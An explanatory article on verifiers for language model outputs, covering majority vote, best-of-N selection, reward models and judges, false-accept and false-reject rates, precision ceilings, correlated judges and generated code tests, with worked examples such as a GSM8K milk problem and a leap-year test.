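# Checking language model outputs with external programs, compared with learned reward models

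## What is a verifier, and how does it choose an answer?

A verifier is any procedure that judges whether a language model's output is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary programs that run tests on code, compare a text's word count with a stated limit, or check a formal proof line by line. Others are trained models that read an answer and return a score or a written critique. Developers can use a verifier to pick one answer out of several when a model is in use, or to provide the reward that training tries to increase.

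Picking an answer is necessary because a language model chooses each word partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce several different answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems. In one of them, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 gallons yesterday evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much money did she make from the sales? She got 50 gallons this morning, which brings the total to 200, and she sold 176 of them, so the answer is $616.

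Suppose a model, called the generator, answers this problem ten times. Each answer is a candidate. Three candidates reach the correct answer, 616. Four use 18 gallons as this morning's milk and get 504, two leave out the evening milking and get 329, and one stops at 176. Someone who has to submit a single answer doesn't know which of these is correct.

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N candidates is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard estimate. They draw a larger batch of M candidates, count the c right ones, and work out how often a random subset of N would include at least one of those:

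$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \binom{M-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

The fraction is the chance that all N picks are wrong. If three of ten candidates are right, pass@1 is 30%, pass@2 is 53%, pass@5 is 92% and pass@10 is 100%. A benchmark's pass@N is the average over all its tasks. No deployed system can count on reaching that figure because, as Park, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Funnel of Thoughts*, picking the right candidate every time would require knowing the answer beforehand.

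Majority vote is the simplest way to choose an answer, and it needs no separate verifier: submit the answer that the most candidates share, even if they make up less than half the total. In *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), a program groups answers that differ only in notation, ignores candidates without a readable answer, and breaks ties at random. With only two candidates, voting is therefore no better than a single try. In the Mrs. Lim example, the vote returns 504, which is wrong. Voting also requires that correct answers can match, which is a problem for computer programs because two correct ones may have hardly a line in common.

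Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and submitting the one the verifier scores highest or, if the verifier only accepts or rejects, any candidate it accepts. Best-of-N would get Mrs. Lim's problem right, where the vote got it wrong, if the verifier ranked one of the three 616s first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

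### How much is lost in the picking

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, 10,000 times each. As the number of candidates increased from 100 to 10,000, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three ways of choosing a candidate without knowing the correct answers: majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

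The vote stalls because, if one candidate in a hundred is right and the others agree on a wrong answer, the wrong answer still wins however many candidates are added. A reward model could in principle have done better. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, even on problems the model seldom solved. Most of the right answers they read were therefore not lucky guesses, and a good enough reward model could have used the reasoning to identify them.

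Newer generators have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Park and colleagues measured six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on two easier sets. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software. It uses two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench V2, which consists of jobs at a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in published software. The verifier is a language model that compares attempts two at a time without knowing the solution.

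| Tasks | N | One try | After selection | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2024 (Brown and colleagues) | 10,000 | not given | about 41% | 98.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (Park and colleagues) | 32 | 60.7% | 75.0%, majority vote | 83.1% |
| AMC and MATH500 (Park and colleagues) | 32 | 93.8% | 96.5%, majority vote | 99.1% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 (Kwok and colleagues) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5%, model verifier | 92.1% |
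| SWE-bench Verified (Kwok and colleagues) | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2%, model verifier | 84.4% |

The rows differ in tasks, generators and N, so the first does not compare directly with the rest, but a ratio helps. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) divides a selector's gain over majority vote by the gain a perfect selector would make. If the baseline is a single try instead, the vote recovers 64% of the possible gain on the AIME problems, while the model verifier recovers 38% on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. Kwok and colleagues call the verifier's share "a large portion of the oracle headroom", which seems generous. Their SWE-bench pool also mixes attempts by three models, the best of which scores 76.8% alone, so selection adds 1.4 points over using that model.

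### The families of verifier

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers mainly by training method. Sorting them by what produces the verdict is more useful for comparing programs with models.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | final answer and known correct answer | match or no match | Math-Verify, which recognises equivalent mathematical expressions |
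| Test execution | program and test cases | pass or fail for each test | running a sorting function on ten lists |
| Constraint checker | output and explicit rules | which rules hold | counting words against a limit of 100 |
| Proof checker | formal statement and formal proof | valid or invalid | Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics |
| Learned reward model | task and candidate | a number | the verifier Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K |
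| Generative verifier | task and one or more candidates | written reasoning, then a verdict or score | a chat model instructed to act as judge |
| Tool-using verifier | task, candidate and access to programs or search | a verdict informed by the tools' output | T1, a language model trained to check answers with tools |

In a tool-based verifier, such as test execution, a constraint checker or a proof checker, the program's output is the verdict. In a tool-using verifier, a model decides which program to run, reads the result and then judges, so it can misread a correct result or run the wrong check. Answer matchers, which compare an output with a reference answer, can be either programs or models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based matcher with thirteen language models doing the same job.

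Within each model family, verifiers also differ in what they judge. An outcome verifier judges the finished answer, while a process verifier judges each step of the reasoning. A process verifier takes more work to train because a person or an automatic procedure has to label the steps.

These families entered common use at different times. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems they again sampled 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have. Results got worse beyond 400 candidates, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that fooled the verifier. In *Competition-Level Code Generation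 with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues sampled up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. They ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them, and grouped the rest by behaviour. With at most ten submissions per problem, the system solved 34.2% of the problems in their validation set. From 2024 on, verdicts from programs became a standard source of reward in training. The Tülu 3 project named the practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 with the first successful large deployments.

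### With and without an answer key

All of this work relied on an answer key, meaning a known correct answer or a trusted set of tests, but at different stages. Cobbe and colleagues used the key to label training solutions; on a new problem, their verifier received only the question and the candidate solution. For AlphaCode, the key was the contest's hidden tests. Li and colleagues limited their filter to information a human contestant would have, which excluded those tests. When a program computes the rewards for training, the key is available throughout. Lambert gives the example of a question about the sum of the primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77.

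Comparisons between verifiers go wrong when they ignore whether a verifier needs the correct answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a typical set of checks for computing rewards and grading results: exact matching, Math-Verify, a judge model that is given the correct answer, and running code on the tests supplied with each problem. The first three cannot choose among answers when nobody knows the correct one, and the fourth can do so only if somebody has written tests. A judge model can also be used without the correct answer, but its accuracy with the answer is poor evidence of its accuracy without it. In the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, a judge with the correct answer only has to notice that 504 is not 616, while a judge without it has to work out what happened to the milk, which is close to solving the problem again.

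In ordinary use, a system usually has to choose an answer without an answer key. A proof checker doesn't need one once somebody has stated the theorem formally. Software is less clear-cut. Brown and colleagues raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Lite, another collection of real software faults, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and they count coding among the fields where such increases directly improve performance. But the tests that decided which attempts succeeded belong to the benchmark, and a programmer with a new bug report may have no test to confirm a repair. The 56% is a pass@250 score, so a system that had to choose one repair without those tests could score well below it.

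Answer keys also contain mistakes. One sample problem printed by Cobbe and colleagues is about a party with 36 cans of soda, where three guests drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That leaves 14 cans, but the printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gives 11. They estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. Brown and colleagues found another wrong answer in the key to GSM8K, on a problem where the larger of their two Llama models never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts.

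### Errors and coverage

A verifier can err in two directions. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of right candidates that it rejects. Suppose a verifier judges 100 candidates, of which 30 are right:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong candidates | 14 | 56 | 70 |

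The false-accept rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%, and the false-reject rate is 3 out of 30, or 10%. For a verifier that gives scores, both rates depend on the threshold the user sets for accepting a candidate. The chance that an accepted candidate is right, here 27 out of 41 or about 66%, also depends on how often the generator is right. If a weaker generator got only 50 candidates in 1,000 right, the same verifier would accept 45 right ones and 190 wrong ones, and the chance would drop to 19%. The possible gain from best-of-N therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

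Published figures do not always use these denominators. Li and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 30 to 60% for older programming datasets and 4% for their own, CodeContests. Their rate is the share of wrong programs among those that passed every test, which would be 14 out of 41 in the table above. False rejects get less attention but are not rare. When Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the CodeContests tests, the tests rejected at least one solution on 35 of 122 problems. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement did not allow. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same candidate.

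Coverage is the share of tasks or candidates on which a verifier can return a usable verdict. Lean cannot return one for the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk until somebody translates it into Lean's formal language, and a matcher cannot return one when a response ends without a final answer to compare. A usable verdict may still be wrong. In an example from Venktesh and colleagues, a simple matcher rejects "120 minutes" because the key has "2 hours", which counts as covered even though the verdict is a false reject.

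Several papers, including *Large Language Monkeys*, use "coverage" to mean pass@N, which describes a generator's performance on a set of tasks. Here, coverage describes a verifier. In the 2024 MATH experiment, pass@N was 98%, but the coverage of tool-based verifiers was zero because the study had no program that could check an answer to a word problem without the key. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes the choice between model verifiers and programs as a trade-off: models can express almost any criterion but are prone to error, while programs are reliable but often limited in what they can check. The flaky and over-strict tests suggest that programs are not always reliable either.

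## How do a verifier's mistakes limit what selection can gain?

A verifier's two error rates and the generator's accuracy determine how often selection yields a correct answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the case where the verifier only accepts or rejects and the system submits a random accepted candidate. For a single task, the formula uses the generator's accuracy p, the verifier's false-accept rate f, and its true-accept rate t, which is one minus the false-reject rate.

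### The success formula

The chance that a candidate is right and the verifier accepts it is a = tp. The chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, right or wrong, is s = a + f(1 − p).

Now put the N candidates in random order and submit the first one the verifier accepts. This amounts to choosing at random among the accepted candidates, because the order has nothing to do with which of them are right. For candidate number i to win and be right, the verifier must reject the i − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and then candidate i must be both right and accepted, which has probability a. Adding these up for every position gives a geometric series:

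$$\text{success} = a\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s)^{i-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s, the precision ceiling, is the chance that an accepted candidate is right, and more sampling doesn't change it. The ceiling was 66% in the earlier example of 100 judged candidates.

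Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by f gives a more useful form:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{(t/f)\,p}{(t/f)\,p + 1 - p}$$

For a given generator, then, the ceiling depends only on the ratio t/f, meaning how many times likelier the verifier is to accept a right candidate than a wrong one. Here are three invented verifiers, each with a generator that is right 30% of the time:

| Verifier | t | f | t/f | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Ceiling |
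|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lenient judge | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Strict proof checker | 0.30 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Which of these verifiers is best depends on how many candidates the system can generate. With four candidates, the proof checker comes last. It overtakes the judge at seven candidates and the test suite at nineteen. The proof checker accepts only about 9% of candidates, so it rejects all four about two times in three. The judge accepts 63% and has almost reached its best result by the fourth candidate.

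Real verifiers are spread over a similar range. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, lists a learned reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, and a language model judge that accepted 33.6% and rejected 16.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, the ceilings would be about 0.93 with the reward model and 0.52 with the judge. The 0.93 is probably too high, because the reward model was tested on wrong answers made by altering right ones, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

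### When the verifier accepts nothing

The formula counts a task as failed if the verifier rejects every candidate. That is harsh on a strict verifier, since the system could still submit something. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study a batch method that returns any one of the candidates in that case. The simplest such fallback, a random pick from the rejected candidates, changes the formula to

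$$\text{success} = p + p(1-p)(t-f)\,\frac{1-(1-s)^{N-1}}{s}$$

This fallback raises the invented proof checker's success rate at N = 4 from 0.31 to 0.47, which is higher than the lenient judge's. It also lets the proof checker overtake the test suite at sixteen candidates instead of nineteen. A second verifier is a better fallback. If the system uses the test suite whenever the proof checker accepts no candidates, and the two make mistakes independently, the success rate at N = 4 is 0.69, slightly higher than with the test suite alone.

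The new formula shows that the right measure of a verifier's quality depends on the number of candidates, N. Mukherjee and colleagues use the difference t − f, known as Youden's index, which ranks the proof checker last of the three, at 0.295, against 0.43 for the judge and 0.85 for the test suite. With two candidates, this difference does determine the ranking, because the gain over a single try is exactly p(1 − p)(t − f). As N grows, the division by s matters more, and the ranking becomes the ranking by t/f.

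With only one candidate, a verifier without a fallback can lower the success rate but not raise it, because there is no other candidate to choose. Iyengar tested this in software repair, using stored attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent from the R2E-Gym project on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The verifier was a language model that read each patch and gave a probability that it was right. One unfiltered attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the system submitted the attempt only if the verifier gave at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%. Because a filtered attempt succeeds only if the patch is right and the verifier accepts it, this drop implies that the verifier rejected about 23% of the right patches.

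On these issues, using no filter worked best with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch, which always produces an answer, did better than any fixed threshold Iyengar tried. The difference was 4.4 points with sixteen attempts.

### Picking the top score

When the top-scoring candidate is submitted, accuracy is limited instead by how often candidates with extremely high scores are correct, because with many candidates the winner almost always has such a score. A verifier can separate correct from incorrect candidates well over most of its score range and still fail to do so at the top.

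Suppose a reward model sorts candidates into three bands, and that the generator is again right 30% of the time:

| Score band | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Share right within band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Bottom | 9.9% | 64.6% | 13% |

The chance of success is the average share of correct candidates across the bands, with each band weighted by the chance that it is the highest any candidate reaches. If R_b is the chance that one candidate falls in band b or below, that weight is R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N for N candidates. In this example, success rises from 30% with one candidate to 58% with four and 75% with sixteen, then drops to 56% with a hundred and about 20% with a thousand. Only one candidate in 200 lands in the top band, so the verifier rarely picks from that band when there are four candidates but nearly always does when there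 are a thousand. A pattern like this would produce the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates. If the choice were instead made at random among candidates in the top two bands, success would level off at about 79%.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares top-score selection with a method that keeps drawing until a candidate's score passes a threshold. It describes the verifier by its ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold moves. If the curve is smooth and starts at zero, both methods approach the same ceiling as the budget grows and the threshold tightens. The formula for this ceiling is the one given earlier, with t/f replaced by the slope of the curve at its starting point. If some threshold accepts a few right candidates and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%. Under mild assumptions, the threshold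 method is more accurate for the same average number of draws, but the actual number can't be fixed in advance and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

Accuracy at large budgets depends on the start of the curve, while accuracy at small budgets depends on the opposite end, where the threshold accepts nearly every answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given budget are compatible with accuracy later falling to 0 or rising to 1. Even if the curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy could still stop improving or eventually rise to 1. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B answering a GSM8K question, verifiers that performed similarly over the first few draws later diverged.

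Most published curves flatten early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by ten candidates. They also found that, for 100 questions, 6,400 generated answers are enough to draw an unbiased curve up to 64 candidates per question. Guaranteeing the whole curve to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence, took 192,000 answers by a standard method and 79,133 by their own method in one study. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, because a very rare answer with a very high score can determine the curve's value at the largest numbers of candidates, and only a large sample can rule out such an answer.

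### Hard tasks collect the false accepts

So far p has described a single task, but benchmarks mix easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar calculates only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second generator. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

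The ceiling is also lower on harder tasks. With the same t and f, the invented test suite has a ceiling of 97% on a task the generator solves 80% of the time, and 16% on a task it solves 2% of the time. Easy tasks usually yield an accepted candidate within the first few draws, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard, and an acceptance on those is more likely to be a mistake.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, model the effect of a verifier's mistakes using easy and hard tasks. Their numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. The share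 rises to 42% for programs accepted on the second attempt and 58% for those accepted on the third.

If a wrong program is no worse than none, those later attempts still help, because some of them succeed. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval with two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

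Human graders have found the same pattern in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier accepted one, and had experts re-mark a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong where the model needed two attempts, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two language models marking the same answers found far fewer errors. Qwen2.5-72B marked only 12.6% wrong in the five-to-eight group, so a developer who used it to audit the verifier would have badly underestimated how often the verifier accepted wrong answers.

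Verifiers can also get worse on hard tasks, though the argument above does not require it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The true-accept rate, t, fell as problems got harder, while the false-accept rate had no consistent relation to difficulty. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer to compare with the candidate's, and when their answer was wrong they rejected correct candidates. On hard tasks, p and t therefore both fall, and each decline lowers the ceiling.

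### Asking more judges

A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. The lenient judge in the first table is a good test case because its rates are close to those Iyengar reports for MATH-500, where a judge chosen at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If judges' mistakes were independent, requiring two judges to both accept an answer would halve f to 0.25, lower t only to 0.86, and raise the ceiling at p = 0.3 from 44% to 60%.

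Judges do not err independently, however, because some wrong answers look right to almost all of them. Iyengar represents this by giving each candidate its own chance of acceptance by a randomly chosen judge. Under a majority vote, a candidate with a chance above one half gets through more often as the number of judges grows, whether or not it is right. If T_k and F_k are the true-accept and false-accept rates of a majority of k calls, going from one call to k lowers the ceiling exactly when

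$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers the ceiling only if it multiplies the false-accept rate by more than it multiplies the true-accept rate. Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. Each judge has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer if it is among 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance if it is among the rest. Judges always accept 90% of the right answers and never accept the other 10%. As the number of judges grows, the false-accept rate rises from 47% toward 60%, the true-accept rate stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% toward 50%. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting any given right answer, voting would raise the true-accept rate from 60% toward 100%, and the ceiling would rise from 46% toward 53% despite the same increase in false accepts.

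Iyengar then compared one call with a majority of nine, using stored answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.05 | down by a factor of 0.75 |
| Right answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.03 | up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Ceiling on individual tasks | fell on 61% of them | rose on 86% of them |
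| Average ceiling | unchanged at about 0.72 | from 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in success, N from 4 to 64 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

MATH-500 meets the condition for harm, but the harm is too small to matter, and the extra calls mainly waste money. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote could correct little. On GPQA the extra calls helped, but a forecast that applied the judges' average accuracy to every question predicted a gain of 10 points at N = 64, about twice the real one. The forecast was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

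Requiring every judge to accept an answer has a related problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) points out that wrong answers that pass the first few checks are the most likely to pass the next. In one of its examples, half the candidates are right, every right one passes, each check rejects 70% of wrong ones, and the results of any two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, compared with 0.2% if the checks were independent. If some wrong answers pass every check, adding more checks can't remove them. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, if 10% of wrong answers pass every check, at most 81% of the accepted answers will be right.

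Extra checks can also make selection worse if they reject some right answers. Another check raises the ceiling only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones among the candidates that have passed so far. When few right answers are sure to pass and a fair number of wrong ones reliably do, the share of right answers among the survivors peaks and then falls as checks are added. Han's results are mathematical, with simulations to test the estimates, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

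Han advises looking for a different kind of check, such as a judge from another model family or a tool, before adding more of the same. A judge from another family may help less than a tool. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine language models which, by Han's account, came from seven families. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one item in the whole set.

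### Stronger generators and fixed tests

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by false-accept rate. The result was nearly the same for ten generators on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. All of these generators date from 2024 or earlier.

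This is probably because a strong model's wrong program is nearly right and fails only on unusual inputs, which a short test suite may not include. Language model judges also have more trouble detecting a strong model's errors. In the mathematics experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The weaker generators more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while the stronger ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

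Learned reward models showed the effect for a simpler reason: they scored the stronger generator's answers higher across the board, which could be corrected by resetting the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers, about what chance would give. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests.

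A stronger generator can have a higher false-accept rate and still gain from testing and end up with better programs. Suppose a weak generator writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them right, and the tests accept every right program and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 45 of the 145 accepted programs are wrong, or 31%. A strong generator gets 900 of 1,000 right, and the tests accept all of those and 30% of the 100 wrong ones. Then only 30 of the 930 accepted programs are wrong, or 3%. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, as Li and colleagues did for CodeContests, and find that it falls as models improve. Iyengar presents the HumanEval result as a replication of theirs, but that result is a rise in the false-accept rate as models improve.

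### Can a weak model make up the difference by sampling?

Stroebl and colleagues use their rate to argue that unlimited sampling cannot always raise a weak model to the level of a strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on one try (p) is higher than the chance that the weak model's accepted program is right (a/s), the weak model does worse no matter how many programs it samples. On HumanEval and MBPP, a/s for several of the weaker models they tested was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one try.

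The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on the verifier. With the invented test suite, a generator that is right 30% of the time has a ceiling of 80%, so it can never match a model that is right 85% of the time on one try. Cutting the suite's false-accept rate from 0.10 to 0.07 raises the ceiling to 85.3%, which is just enough to match that model. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which they say accept no wrong proofs. In their data, tasks with poor tests produce most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks they analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were right.

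The measurements rest on several assumptions. Stroebl and colleagues treat HumanEval+ and its MBPP counterpart as ground truth, and they left out tasks where a program passed the larger suite but failed the original one, so their verifier never rejects a right program. This favours the weak models, because false rejections would lower t and therefore the ceiling. People wrote the tests, whereas a system facing a new problem may have to rely on tests written by a model, which wrongly accept and wrongly reject more programs. The weak model also gets no feedback from failed attempts, and the system submits the first program that passes. AlphaCode instead grouped passing programs by their behaviour. If the right programs agree with one another and the wrong ones fail in different ways, a method like that can exceed a/s with the same tests.

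Zhou and colleagues found that filtering solutions with a verifier can narrow the gap between weak and strong generators. They had GPT-4o filter 64 solutions per problem from each generator and measured the share of right answers among those it accepted. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the three times larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole sets of problems, most gaps between weak and strong models shrank by 30 to 50%. The gaps shrank because GPT-4o caught more of the weak models' mistakes. A smaller gap does not rule out a ceiling on what selection can gain, and the remaining 2.5 points may still matter to a developer choosing between the two Gemma models.

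## What can a program check when the right answer is unknown?

A code test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. Inputs are easy to produce, since a computer can generate thousands in a second. The expected output is harder to get because somebody has to work out the right answer for that input. Without an answer key, the expected output has to come from the person who set the task, an older version of the program, a language model's prediction, other candidate programs, or the wording of the task.

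### Running the tests

A testing system runs each candidate program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, so that faulty code can't damage anything or run forever. For each test, it gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected output. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. The system ends up with a list of passes and failures for each candidate.

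The simplest rule is to submit the candidate that passes the most tests. Ties are common because a handful of tests can sort candidates into only a few groups. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) break ties among the candidates that pass the supplied tests by submitting the one whose text the generator gave the highest average probability. With eight candidates and this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model in the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family came within 0.1 points of a single try by the 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP+, which is MBPP with extra tests. It beat the larger model's single try on three other benchmarks.

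In software repair, the original program is another source of expected outputs. Most projects come with tests, and a repair should not break the ones that already pass. Tests used this way are called regression tests. Agentless, a repair system, records which tests pass before the repair, uses a language model to select those related to the edited code, and rejects any candidate patch that makes one of them fail. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that the model may select an irrelevant test that a good patch fails, or leave out a test that would have exposed a bad patch. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes a case of the second error. Agentless had chosen a wrong patch, which failed five tests from parts of the suite that Agentless had left out. Those failures let the right patch rise in the ranking.

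Regression tests can't show that a patch fixes a bug, because the faulty program already passed them. To check the fix, a system needs a reproduction test, which fails on the faulty program and should pass once the bug is fixed. Until a correct fix exists, the system can confirm only that the test fails, and it might fail for the wrong reason. In some cases in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, a reproduction test led the system to choose a wrong patch.

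A test that fails before the known repair and passes after it has been shown to distinguish only those two versions of the program. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the test may still cover only one example of the required behaviour, or depend on a name or message that appears only in the known repair. It may also run the changed line without checking the result, so a high share of executed lines is a poor guide to how many errors the tests would catch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore scores a set of generated tests on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same bug, which directly measures how often the tests reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones.

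### One bad test

When nobody has supplied tests, a language model can write them, predicting the expected outputs itself. Suppose the task is a function that says whether a year is a leap year. The rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. Function A follows the rule. Function B treats every century year as an ordinary year, and function C checks only whether 4 divides the year. A model writes four tests, and makes the same mistake in the last one as function B does:

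| Test | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | pass | pass | pass |
| 2023 is not | pass | pass | pass |
| 1900 is not | pass | pass | fail |
| 2000 is not (bad test: it was one) | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | 3 | 4 | 2 |

B passes more tests than A, and a system that requires a candidate to pass every test would reject A, which is correct, and accept B, which is wrong. Deleting the bad test would leave A and B tied at three passes each. To distinguish them, the suite needs a correct test for the year 2000 or another multiple of 400.

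This kind of error is likely when one model writes both the code and the tests. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which studies programs for industrial controllers, has the model write the tests first, in a separate session, and withholds them from the session that writes the code. According to the paper, this stops the model from fitting either one to the other, but the same misreading of the task can still appear in both.

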